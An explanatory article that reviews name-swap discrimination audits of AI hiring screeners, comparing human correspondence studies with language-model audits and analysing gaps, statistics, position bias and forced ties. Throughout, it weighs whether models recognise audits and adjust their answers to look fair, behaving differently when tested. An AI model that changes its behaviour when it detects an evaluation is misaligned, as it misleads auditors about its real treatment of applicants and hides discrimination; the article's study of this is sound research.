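# Do Language Models Behave Differently When a Hiring Prompt Looks Like a Discrimination Audit?

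## How hiring audits work and how a model could notice one

Some employers now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the first reading of job applications. The model reads a job posting and a candidate's details and returns a decision or a score. United States law forbids employers from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, so researchers test these models for discrimination. A common test is the name-swap audit, in which a researcher submits the same application under two names that suggest different races or genders and compares the answers.

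In a simple hiring audit, a prompt instructs a model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The prompt includes a posting for an administrative assistant in Chicago and a short profile of Emily Walsh, who has a two-year degree and has worked for four years at a reception desk and two in an insurance office. A second prompt is identical except that the candidate is named Lakisha Washington. (This is a simplified version of a set-up that Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran on fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*) If the model gives both candidates the same answer across thousands of such pairs, the auditor reports equal treatment. But the model might decide differently if nothing in the prompt suggested a test.

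Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model screening job applicants that recognised an audit and adjusted its answers would pass, but the result would show only how it behaves when audited.

### Audits of human employers

The name-swap audit is a type of correspondence audit, in which researchers send out fictitious applications that are alike except for a signal of race, gender or another trait, and compare the responses. The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). The paper criticizes studies that sent pairs of trained testers, one White and one from a minority, to interview for the same job. The testers knew the study's purpose and could bias an interview without meaning to, a problem that written applications avoid.

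In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but the researchers dropped them because many of the people asked didn't identify them as Black. They then assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.20 percentage points.

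Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Within thirty days, the companies contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 points after adjusting for the other traits that the researchers had randomised. Later papers sometimes report this gap differently. Gao and colleagues give it as 1.6 points, which affects their comparison with a model's gap. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so the average gap doesn't reliably show how any one employer behaves.

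Neither team sent recruiters résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four different résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters. Their White and Black applicants matched on average across thousands of résumés, not in individual pairs. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to keep employers from detecting the experiment, and never used the same name, email address or phone number twice with one company.

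### What happens when employers notice

Researchers need these precautions because employers do sometimes notice audits. In *Testing for Discrimination against Lesbians of Different Marital Status*, Weichselbaumer (2013) began by sending Berlin firms with office vacancies three matched applications, from a single heterosexual woman, a married heterosexual woman and a lesbian. Although the photographs, layouts, schools and past employers all differed, two of the first hundred or so firms noticed. One asked whether this was a test, and the other contacted the job portal about it. German recruiters had reason to be alert because the press had covered an earlier audit with Turkish names and there was public talk of people applying for jobs only to sue. Weichselbaumer stopped the experiment and restarted it with one application per firm.

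When Weichselbaumer pooled the early applications with the later Berlin ones, the single lesbian candidate appeared to have a 10-point advantage over the single heterosexual one. The advantage vanished once the analysis accounted for which applications had gone out in sets, because the heterosexual candidate had lost callbacks in those sets. Weichselbaumer suggests that more than those two firms had grown suspicious and wanted to look friendly to minorities. If so, their suspicion produced a gap in the wrong direction, which is arguably worse than no gap.

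Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, estimated the effect in mortgage lending rather than hiring. They emailed 118 American loan officers four times each, a week apart, twice as a same-gender couple and twice as a different-gender couple, and counted the replies. Across all four emails, the reply rate was 11.4 percentage points lower for same-gender couples. When the researchers kept only the first two weeks and excluded any second email from a same-gender couple, the gap grew to 27.2 points. They concluded that detection pushes measured discrimination towards zero.

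However, no loan officer told the researchers about noticing the audit. The researchers inferred detection from how replies changed from week to week. By the fourth email, officers were answering same-gender couples *more* often than different-gender ones. Officers who had simply tired of similar enquiries might produce part of that pattern. Sending several applications also does not always spoil an audit. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment from 2016 and 2017 that sent four applications to each of 9,220 American job advertisements. The paper's tests found no sign that one application affected the treatment of another.

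In Berlin and among the loan officers, repetition probably gave the audits away, because a recipient with several similar messages can compare them. How the auditor builds the prompt determines whether a language model can make the same comparison.

### What changes when the employer is a model

Audits of language models can be much larger than audits of companies. Gao and colleagues gave each of their fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications, which produced more than 670,000 decisions on race alone, about eight times as many as Kline and colleagues could collect from companies. Auditing a model also doesn't take up recruiters' time with fictitious candidates. And auditors can send pairs of applications that are identical except for the trait being tested, which earlier researchers avoided.

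Exact twins allow a finer measurement. Call two applications that differ only in the name and receive different decisions a discordant pair. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate advances, *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and *n* the number of all pairs. Then

callback gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

in percentage points, where a positive figure favours White names. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs *b* is 60 and *c* is 40. The gap is 2 points, yet the two names received different answers in 100 pairs. Had *b* and *c* both been 50, the gap would have been zero with just as many discordant pairs. So a gap of zero does not show that the name made no difference to anyone. Some discordance may be plain noise, because models usually pick their words with a degree of randomness. Gao and colleagues turned that randomness down to zero.

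The auditor also controls every word that the model reads. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not see what else recruiters had in front of them, and they worried that some employers might not notice the names. An auditor can check whether a model picks up such signals by asking it. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked the models they were auditing, which dated from 2023 and 2024, to state each candidate's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended signal more than 90 percent of the time.

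Control has a price, though. If something in the prompt looks like a test, the auditor put it there.

### What the model can see

In a separate-prompt audit, such as the Emily Walsh example, the model sees each application without its twin, and only the auditor compares the two. Unless the surrounding software stores earlier conversations, nothing carries over from one prompt to the next, so the model could process all 24,024 pairs without ever being in the position of the Berlin recruiters.

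The remaining possible clues are those in a single application. An invented profile may be tidier than a real one, with every field filled in and no unusual career moves. The format of the prompt is another possible clue. Gao and colleagues supplied the profile as JSON, a structured data format, and required a reply of exactly one lowercase word. That looks artificial to a person, but commercial software might well prompt a model in much the same way, so it is unclear how much a model could conclude from it.

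A model could also notice an audit from the applicants' names. Gao and colleagues took theirs from lists published by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. Four of those names appear in the title of Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 article, and a model trained on a large share of the public internet has very probably encountered them in sentences about discrimination. But Bertrand and Mullainathan chose Black names that are quite common among Black Americans, so a single application from a Lakisha Washington would look like an ordinary application.

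A model can notice a side-by-side audit much more easily, because it sees two or more candidates in one prompt and chooses between them or ranks them. If the résumés are identical apart from the names, two people have the same degree, employers, dates and sentences, but one is called Emily and the other Lakisha. Real applicant pools do not contain such pairs. A model would not need to know the research literature to find this strange, and the Berlin firms grew suspicious of applications that were far less alike.

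Auditors can disguise a side-by-side audit by making the candidates differ in quality as well as name, so that no single prompt shows identical applications under different names. They then swap the names between prompts. Bertrand and Mullainathan's mix of stronger and weaker résumés is a forerunner of this method.

If the gap differs between the two layouts, that is not enough to show that the model recognized the audit. The layouts also set different tasks, which could change the gap even for a model with no evaluation awareness. A model that reads one application compares it with its own standard and may well accept both twins. A model that must pick one of two otherwise identical candidates can use only their names and the order in which they appear.

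### Three questions that need separate evidence

People who argue over whether to trust an audit tend to conflate three questions: whether the model can recognise the audit, whether recognition changes its decision, and whether the audit's inputs resemble the applications that a working screener reads. Answering "no" to any one of them leaves the other two open.

On recognition, the most direct evidence is verbalised awareness, meaning that the model states in its reasoning or its answer that it takes the input for a test. Its absence proves little. Gao and colleagues allowed a one-word answer, and they switched off the written reasoning of the models that normally reason before they reply. A suspicion, if there was one, had nowhere to appear. (Switching off the reasoning may also have made suspicion less likely. The design cannot separate the two.)

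A model that recognises an audit may still give the answer it would have given anyway, in which case its awareness does not distort the measurement. To find out, a researcher has to vary the model's suspicion while holding the application fixed, which is a different experiment from asking the model whether something looks like a test. The direction of any change is also not obvious beforehand. Weichselbaumer thought that suspicious employers might favour the minority candidate, or might answer at random to see how the experiment unfolds. Similarly, recognition by a model could shrink a gap that favours White names, turn it into one that favours Black names, or just add noise.

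Even if a model never suspects an audit, its behavior in one may not match its behavior on real applications. A short profile for an entry-level job leaves out most of what a real application contains, and a name may affect the model's judgment differently when there is more to read. Gaebler and colleagues partly addressed this by starting from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, complete with résumés and transcripts of recorded interviews. They rewrote each application in eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two genders.

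They also point to a limit that more realistic application materials would not fix. If a screening system deleted names and pronouns before the model read anything, a name-swap audit would correctly find that names had no effect. Yet when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from their own applications, models could still infer the candidates' race and gender accurately from what was left. The audit would miss any discrimination based on those remaining cues, whether or not the model had noticed the audit.

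## What name-swap audits of language models have found

Separate-prompt audits of language models mostly find small gaps, often favouring Black names, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers favoured White names. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, the most of any of these audits. Seven clearly favoured Black names and one favoured White names. The other six had gaps too small to distinguish from zero after correcting for the number of models tested.

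### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues sampled 6,007 real American postings for entry-level jobs to match the mix of large companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment. For nearly every posting, they generated four pairs of candidates, with schools and past employers that suited the job's area and industry. Each model evaluated the resulting 48,048 applications.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 and the oldest in the group, advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The callback gap is therefore

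100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12

percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues describe this as larger than the gap among human employers, but it is about the same as Kline and colleagues' adjusted figure of 2.1 points. Even that comparison is loose, because the companies contacted about a quarter of their applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91 percent. With so few rejections overall, a gap of 2 points means that the model turned down roughly 10 percent of Black-named candidates and 8 percent of White-named ones.

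No later model significantly favoured White names. The table gives Gao and colleagues' figures. A positive gap means the model favoured White names over Black names, or male names over female names, and a negative gap means the reverse.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs, race | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 1,396 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 1,775 | +0.11 |
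| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 895 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 2,803 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 2,282 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 1,942 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 1,667 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 908 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 547 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 975 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 2,219 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 1,335 | −0.63 |
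| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 1,406 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 3,643 | −0.84 |

The gender audit used 48,048 pairs per model. Ten of the thirteen models favoured women, mostly by less than a point, though Claude 3 Haiku favoured them by 5.80 points. GPT-3.5-turbo was again an exception, favouring men by 1.92 points.

Gao and colleagues report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models. They suggest that alignment, the training developers use to make a model behave as they want, shifted both gaps through a common mechanism. But the correlation depends on one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. It is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both figures, and about −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. If one mechanism did shift both gaps, it did so very unevenly, since Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in favour of Black names but an unremarkable gender gap, and Claude 3 Haiku has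 the largest gap in favour of women but no significant race gap.

In the paper's tables, GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of applications in the race audit and 45 percent in the gender audit, although the instructions were the same. The paper does not explain the difference. When a model's approval rate can change that much between two runs of supposedly the same test, gaps of a few tenths of a point deserve some caution.

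### Why only the discordant pairs count

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, to judge whether a split of 953 to 443 could be chance. The test ignores pairs in which both candidates received the same answer. These pairs add either one acceptance to both groups' totals or none, so they don't affect the difference between the totals.

A discordant pair always favours one group. If the model had no overall preference between White and Black names, discordant pairs would fall either way like tosses of a fair coin. The difference *b* − *c* would then average zero, with a variance of *b* + *c*. Squaring the difference and dividing by the variance gives a number that statisticians can compare with a known distribution (chi-squared, with one degree of freedom):

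χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The 1 is a small correction, needed because counts are whole numbers and the distribution is continuous. For GPT-3.5-turbo,

χ² = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6

A fair coin would produce a chi-squared value above 3.84 only one time in twenty. The result was White in 953 of 1,396 cases, compared with about 698 expected from a fair coin.

The test's formula does not include the total number of pairs. If GPT-3.5-turbo had produced the same discordant pairs in an audit ten times as large, the gap would have shrunk to 0.21 points, but the test result would still have been 185.6. The test measures how lopsided the disagreements are, so the gap is needed to see how much difference they make to applicants as a group.

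The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs that share a job posting are not. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings 2,000 times. The resampling gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and overturned none of their main results.

GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, showed almost no net preference by race. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 904, a gap of 0.14 percentage points in favour of Black names (χ² = 0.58). Gao and colleagues see a progression in OpenAI's models, from favouring White names, through GPT-4o-mini's preference for Black names, to neutrality as alignment techniques matured. But GPT-5.4-mini was more sensitive to names than GPT-3.5-turbo. Changing the name changed its answer in 7.4 percent of pairs, compared with 5.8 percent for the older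 model, and the net gap was small because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. It is unclear how much of that sensitivity has to do with race, because each pair also replaced one particular name with another, and the paper has no pairs of two White names to show how often that alone changes an answer.

### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler and colleagues used much longer prompts and got a different result for GPT-3.5. Each prompt combined one of their teaching applications with a job description. The model wrote a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, scored professionalism, experience and fit, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the person. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), extended the audit from eight models to eleven.

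The researchers first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applicants using their unaltered applications. It gave the top score more often to women than to men, and more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones. But when the researchers counted a 4 as good enough to hire, White applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic ones. These estimates were imprecise, and groups of real applicants may differ in their qualifications, so the comparison could not establish bias in either direction.

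The researchers made eight versions of each application. They changed more than the name, so this was a correspondence audit but not strictly a name-swap audit. They matched titles and pronouns to the assigned gender and removed mentions of husbands, wives and ethnic background. A historically Black college or a women's college would have contradicted some of the new identities, so they replaced every applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. The names came from North Carolina's voter file, twenty for each combination of race and gender. Most of the failures to state an applicant's race and gender came from weaker models, such as Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, which sometimes refused or replied with nonsense.

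Gaebler and colleagues found that the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial gaps than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to the article's *Supplemental Material*, these score gaps translate into hiring rates that differ by a few percentage points. The differences in hiring rates are largest when only applicants with the top score are hired.

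The researchers then varied the set-up, using only GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four times by having a model translate it into a foreign language and back. They dropped the written summary, left out the interview transcripts, and moved the job from a racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. In another variant, they told the model to follow the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The gaps changed slightly, often by no more than estimation error would explain, and the general pattern remained.

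GPT-3.5 favoured White people and men in one audit, and women and minorities in the other. The teams may have used different versions of the model. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues give only the general model name and a release date of May 2023. The tasks also differed in almost every respect, from the length of the application to the form of the answer, and changing the answer format alone can affect the results about as much as changing the names.

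Audits can disagree even when they test the same version of a model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

### Black men and Black women

Averaging a race gap over men and women can hide opposite effects in the two groups. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They downloaded 25,000 real résumés for twenty entry-level jobs and randomly drew work histories, degrees and skills from them. They then gave each fictitious résumé a name that signalled race and gender. As in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the groups had similar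 qualifications on average, but individual résumés were not matched in pairs. The journal *PNAS Nexus* published a version covering more models in 2025.

Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. Because the four groups were of equal size, the overall race gap can be calculated from these figures. Black candidates averaged (0.379 − 0.303) / 2, or 0.038 points above White men, and White candidates averaged (0.223 + 0) / 2, or about 0.112. The difference of 0.074 points in favour of White candidates matches the researchers' estimate of the overall race gap and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Reporting only that figure would have hidden a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women, each at least four times as large.

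These effects are small on a 100-point scale, but the model usually gave scores in multiples of five. An average loss of 0.303 points would result if about six in every hundred Black men scored five points lower, which would put some of them below a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 percent of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, White women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

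*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary of the published version, reports results for five models from four developers. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. Gaebler and colleagues also audited two of the five, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Gaebler and colleagues estimated one effect for race and another for gender, and a penalty confined to Black men could be present in their data without showing up in either estimate.

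Gao and colleagues also report only a combined result for men and women. The two candidates in each of their race pairs have the same gender, so their data could be used to check whether Black men and Black women fare differently. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points overall, but the gap may not be the same for both.

An and colleagues also found that the advantage for women was larger, and the penalty for Black men smaller, for applicants in California or New York than for those in Florida, Georgia or Texas. They suggest that the model was responding to the state's politics, but call the evidence only suggestive because it covers five states. The finding is slightly at odds with the West Virginia test, in which changing the location made little difference.

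### Earlier audits and what a name signals

At least one language model was already favouring women and minorities in 2023. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, including job offers, loans, visas and parole, and varied the person's age, race and gender. They recorded the probability that Claude 2 would answer yes, which can reveal a preference too weak to change the answer itself.

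When prompts stated race and gender outright, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-White group over White men, and it disfavoured people over 60. When only a name signalled race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Job applications seldom describe a candidate as a "white female accountant", as one of the explicit prompts did, so those prompts looked less like real applications. But the simpler explanation for their larger effects is probably that they signalled race and gender more strongly.

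Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found strong preferences for White names. They tested three embedding models rather than chatbots. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put names on 554 résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and treated the closest tenth of résumés as selected. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did better than women's in 51.9 percent and worse in 11.1 percent. Black men's names never did better than White men's.

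The racial result depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main test, White names were about five and a half times as common as Black names in a large collection of text, roughly in proportion to the two groups' shares of the population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models preferred Black names in 51.9 percent of the tests and White names in 22.2 percent. Much of the apparent preference for White people may therefore have been a preference for common names. Such a preference could still harm real Black applicants, who tend to have rarer names, but an audit would then be measuring the effect of name frequency as well as race.

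More recent work finds the same problem with chat models. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), models from several developers agreed completely on which race each name suggested, but they also read social status and familiarity into the names. Some rated Black names as the least familiar, and none took a White name to signal lower status. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several ways of signalling the same group and finds that their effects differ. A name-swap audit therefore measures how a model reacts to a set of names, and race accounts for only part of that reaction.

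### Telling a model not to discriminate

Tamkin and colleagues also found an apparently easy remedy, which was to append short statements to their prompts. In one, they told Claude 2 that it was illegal to consider protected characteristics such as race and sex. In another, they added that a technical quirk had forced the sender to include these characteristics, and asked the model to decide as if they had been removed. Each statement eliminated most of the gap. On the paper's scale, a score of 1 means that a 50 percent chance of a yes becomes 73 percent. With either statement, the average score fell to about 0.15, which turns 50 percent into roughly 54 percent. The decisions still correlated at about 92 percent with the originals, so Claude 2 had not started giving everyone the same answer.

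Later audits have had less success with such instructions. The pattern Gaebler and colleagues found persisted when they used the EEOC instruction. An and colleagues added real job postings to their prompt, with and without an equal-opportunity statement, and their results held in both cases. Anti-bias prompts have also failed in more realistic settings that include details about the employer.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports the most direct test of the idea on hiring. The experiments date from 2024 and used models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt contained one of 120 real résumés with a male or female name, or with a neutral name followed by pronouns. In separate prompts, the researchers asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14.46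 percent more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés. Yet most of the models offered women slightly less pay, and the overall difference was under three cents on the dollar.

The researchers then added a sentence that told the model to uphold company values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. In other runs, they asked it to explain its answer. Neither change consistently reduced the gaps. With one of these prompts, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. Asking for reasons also made the models 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone, depending on the set-up.

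It is unclear why the early remedy worked so much better. Tamkin and colleagues used unusually forceful wording that told the model exactly which information to disregard. They also used one model and paragraph-long descriptions. A general appeal to fairness gives a model less guidance, and mentioning diversity might even lead a model that already favours women to favour them more.

### Why did the direction change?

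The contrast between generations is less clear than Gao and colleagues' table suggests. Their evidence for the older pattern comes from one model, GPT-3.5, which favoured women in two other audits. Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured women and most minorities, and the models of similar age in Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment mostly favoured women. In a recent audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Still, the lack of a significant preference for White names in thirteen later models from eight developers needs some explanation, as do the preferences for Black and female names.

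Most of these researchers suspect post-training, the stage at which developers train a model that has already learned from a huge body of text to give the kinds of answers they want. Gaebler and colleagues hypothesise that the gaps come from efforts at this stage to correct bias. Tamkin and colleagues had already suggested two ways post-training could produce such gaps. The people who rated the model's answers might have had different preferences from the median American voter, or the model might have generalised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism to treating the groups concerned more favourably.

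If post-training created a general preference of this kind, it would presumably affect how the model treats real applicants as well. The gaps persisted with real application files and reworded prompts, which supports this explanation. The penalty for Black men is harder to explain this way, since a general preference for minorities should have helped them. An and colleagues suggest that debiasing overcompensated for some biases and introduced others, which may be true but could explain nearly any result.

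Post-training might instead have had a much narrower effect. Bertrand and Mullainathan's design has been public for more than twenty years, and Tamkin and colleagues publicly released their prompts. A developer could test a model on such material and keep adjusting the training until the results looked acceptable. The model might then do well on short profiles with names that signal a demographic group and a yes-or-no question, but behave differently elsewhere, even if it did not recognise those prompts as tests.

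Gerszberg and colleagues' pay results are consistent with such training, because the models favoured women on the question auditors usually ask but not on the one they ask less often. But models could also have learned lower pay for women from text that reflects real pay gaps, and never been trained against it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that other researchers also suspect debiasing corrected surface-level gender bias but left more complex stereotypes intact.

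A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Gerszberg and colleagues come close to this idea when they speculate that a model may overcompensate when it "senses it may be at risk of answering in a biased way". However, a model could react this way to a real applicant too. If a Black or female name is enough to trigger the reaction, it will also occur in ordinary use, and the audit will have measured the model's real behavior. The audit misleads only if the reaction depends on signs that the application is not genuine.

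A model that adjusts its answers to look fair could easily produce a gap. In a separate-prompt audit, it sees each twin in a different prompt, so it cannot compare its two answers and make them match. It can try to ignore the name or lean towards the candidate whose rejection would look worse. Leaning would produce a gap in favour of Black and female names. Most of the later models showed a gap in that direction, and Weichselbaumer suspected one in the same direction among the Berlin firms. General training against bias would produce the same gap, as would training on familiar audit formats if it overcorrected.

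Comparing models does not settle whether recognising an audit changes their behaviour, because models differ in several ways at once. A newer model has usually had different post-training, has probably encountered more published audits and may be better at recognising tests. Even two Llama models from the same developer differed, with the smaller one favouring Black names by 3.01 points and the larger one by an insignificant 0.16. The larger model may have recognised the audit and adjusted its answers to be neutral, or its developer may have trained it better.

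Of all the variations in these audits, the EEOC instruction comes closest to testing recognition. Mentioning discrimination law might well lead a model to recognise an audit, yet the gaps hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against recognition as the cause, because Gaebler and colleagues tried the instruction only on GPT-3.5, an old model that may have had little ability to recognise a test, and because employers can have ordinary reasons to mention the law.

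## Effects created by the answer format and the constructed résumés

Even if a model does not recognise that it is being audited, an audit can show a gap that would not appear in ordinary use, or miss one that would. The auditor decides whether the model may call two candidates equal, which candidate comes first and what the invented résumés contain. These choices can affect the result more than the applicants' race or gender does, so researchers have to rule them out as the cause before they attribute a difference between two audits to evaluation awareness.

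### Forbidding ties

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. The versions differed only in a closing section on community work, activities and interests, which suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or none in particular. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made 41,717 side-by-side comparisons. Some prompts forbade ties, and others allowed or encouraged them.

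When the models had to choose between a minority candidate and an Anglo one, the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) was 0.39. Since the two rates must add up to 100 percent, this corresponds to rates of about 28 and 72 percent. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But when the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94 percent of pairs, and the disparity disappeared. Even if a model tied 94 percent of pairs and chose the Anglo candidate in all the others, counting each tie as half a win for each side would give rates of 47 and 53 percent, a ratio of 0.89.

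A forced choice exaggerates small preferences because it records which candidate the model favours but not how strongly. Chen and Xiao set the models to give their most probable answer every time, so a model that gives one candidate a probability of 51 percent and the other 49 percent will always pick the first. When they asked for a separate suitability score for each résumé, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

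A preference for one position in the prompt can create a group difference even if the model ignores ethnicity. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the two candidates in each pair and picks the first-listed one 90 percent of the time. If the auditor lists the Anglo candidate first in 70 of 100 pairs, Anglo candidates win 63 of those 70 pairs and 3 of the other 30. They win 66 pairs in total and the other group wins 34, an impact ratio of 0.52. Running every pair in both orders would give each group half the wins.

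Even when the order is balanced, a strong position effect can hide a real preference. If position decides 80 of 100 answers and the Anglo candidate wins the other 20, balancing splits the 80 evenly and the Anglo candidate wins 60 to 40 overall. This looks like a moderate lean, although the model preferred the Anglo candidate every time position did not decide the answer.

The models Chen and Xiao tested overwhelmingly chose the first-listed candidate, and they also tended to choose the fuller résumé. In one set of forced choices, the researchers paired each résumé with a copy that lacked the closing section, and tested both orders. Résumés with a group-neutral closing section won 64.8 percent of the time, while those whose section suggested an ethnic background won between 58.8 and 63.4 percent, depending on the group. The lowest-scoring group was therefore 6 points behind the group-neutral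 version, but an auditor who saw only its 58.8 percent win rate against the shorter copy might conclude that the models favoured that group.

Chen and Xiao attribute these results to a preference for completeness. That explains why every version beat the shorter copy, but not why the neutral text did better than all five ethnic versions, including the Anglo one. They also attribute the ratio of 0.39 to position and format, without working out how much each contributed.

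Studies differ on which position models favour, so auditors cannot assume that models prefer the first candidate and correct for that. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, also found that most models preferred the first-listed candidate when the outcome was favourable. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the opposite in four recent open-weight models. It paired stronger and weaker résumés for 14 jobs in India, and all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, picked it less than half the time when it came first. The paper also cites Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, in which ties and order preferences were comparable in size to the demographic effects.

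The usual precaution is to balance the order in which the two résumés appear. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes using each order for half of the pairs, which avoids running every pair twice.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious, and it is a poor measure of how strongly the models preferred Anglo candidates. But an employer that has a model rank applicants and interviews only the top few also forces the model to choose, and a slight preference could then keep some applicants from getting interviews. The ratio is misleading only if the deployed screener doesn't force such choices.

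### When a tie means indecision

Allowing ties has a weakness too, because a model may declare one whenever a decision is difficult. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They collected 186 job descriptions and listed the qualifications each job required or preferred. Language models then wrote résumés that met the requirements exactly, and produced stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications. The researchers defined a valid screener as one that picks the candidate who has all the other's qualifications and more, and declares a tie when the relevant qualifications are identical.

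When the candidates differed by one qualification, the nine models picked the stronger candidate in 44 to 93 percent of pairs. When they differed by three, the range was 73 to 99 percent. For most models, over 90 percent of the errors were unjustified ties rather than choices of the weaker candidate.

Castleman and colleagues then repeated the test with real, anonymised software-engineering résumés from Reddit. When one candidate was better qualified, Llama-3.3-70B picked that candidate in 43 percent of pairs and declared a tie in the other 57 percent. It also declared a tie in 98 percent of equally qualified pairs, so it would look almost perfectly fair to an auditor who tested only those pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied nearly all of the equal pairs but still picked the better candidate in 90 percent of the unequal ones, so its ties are much better evidence that it ignored irrelevant differences.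 Chen and Xiao did not compare clearly unequal candidates, so it is hard to tell whether the models they tested behave more like Llama or Gemini.

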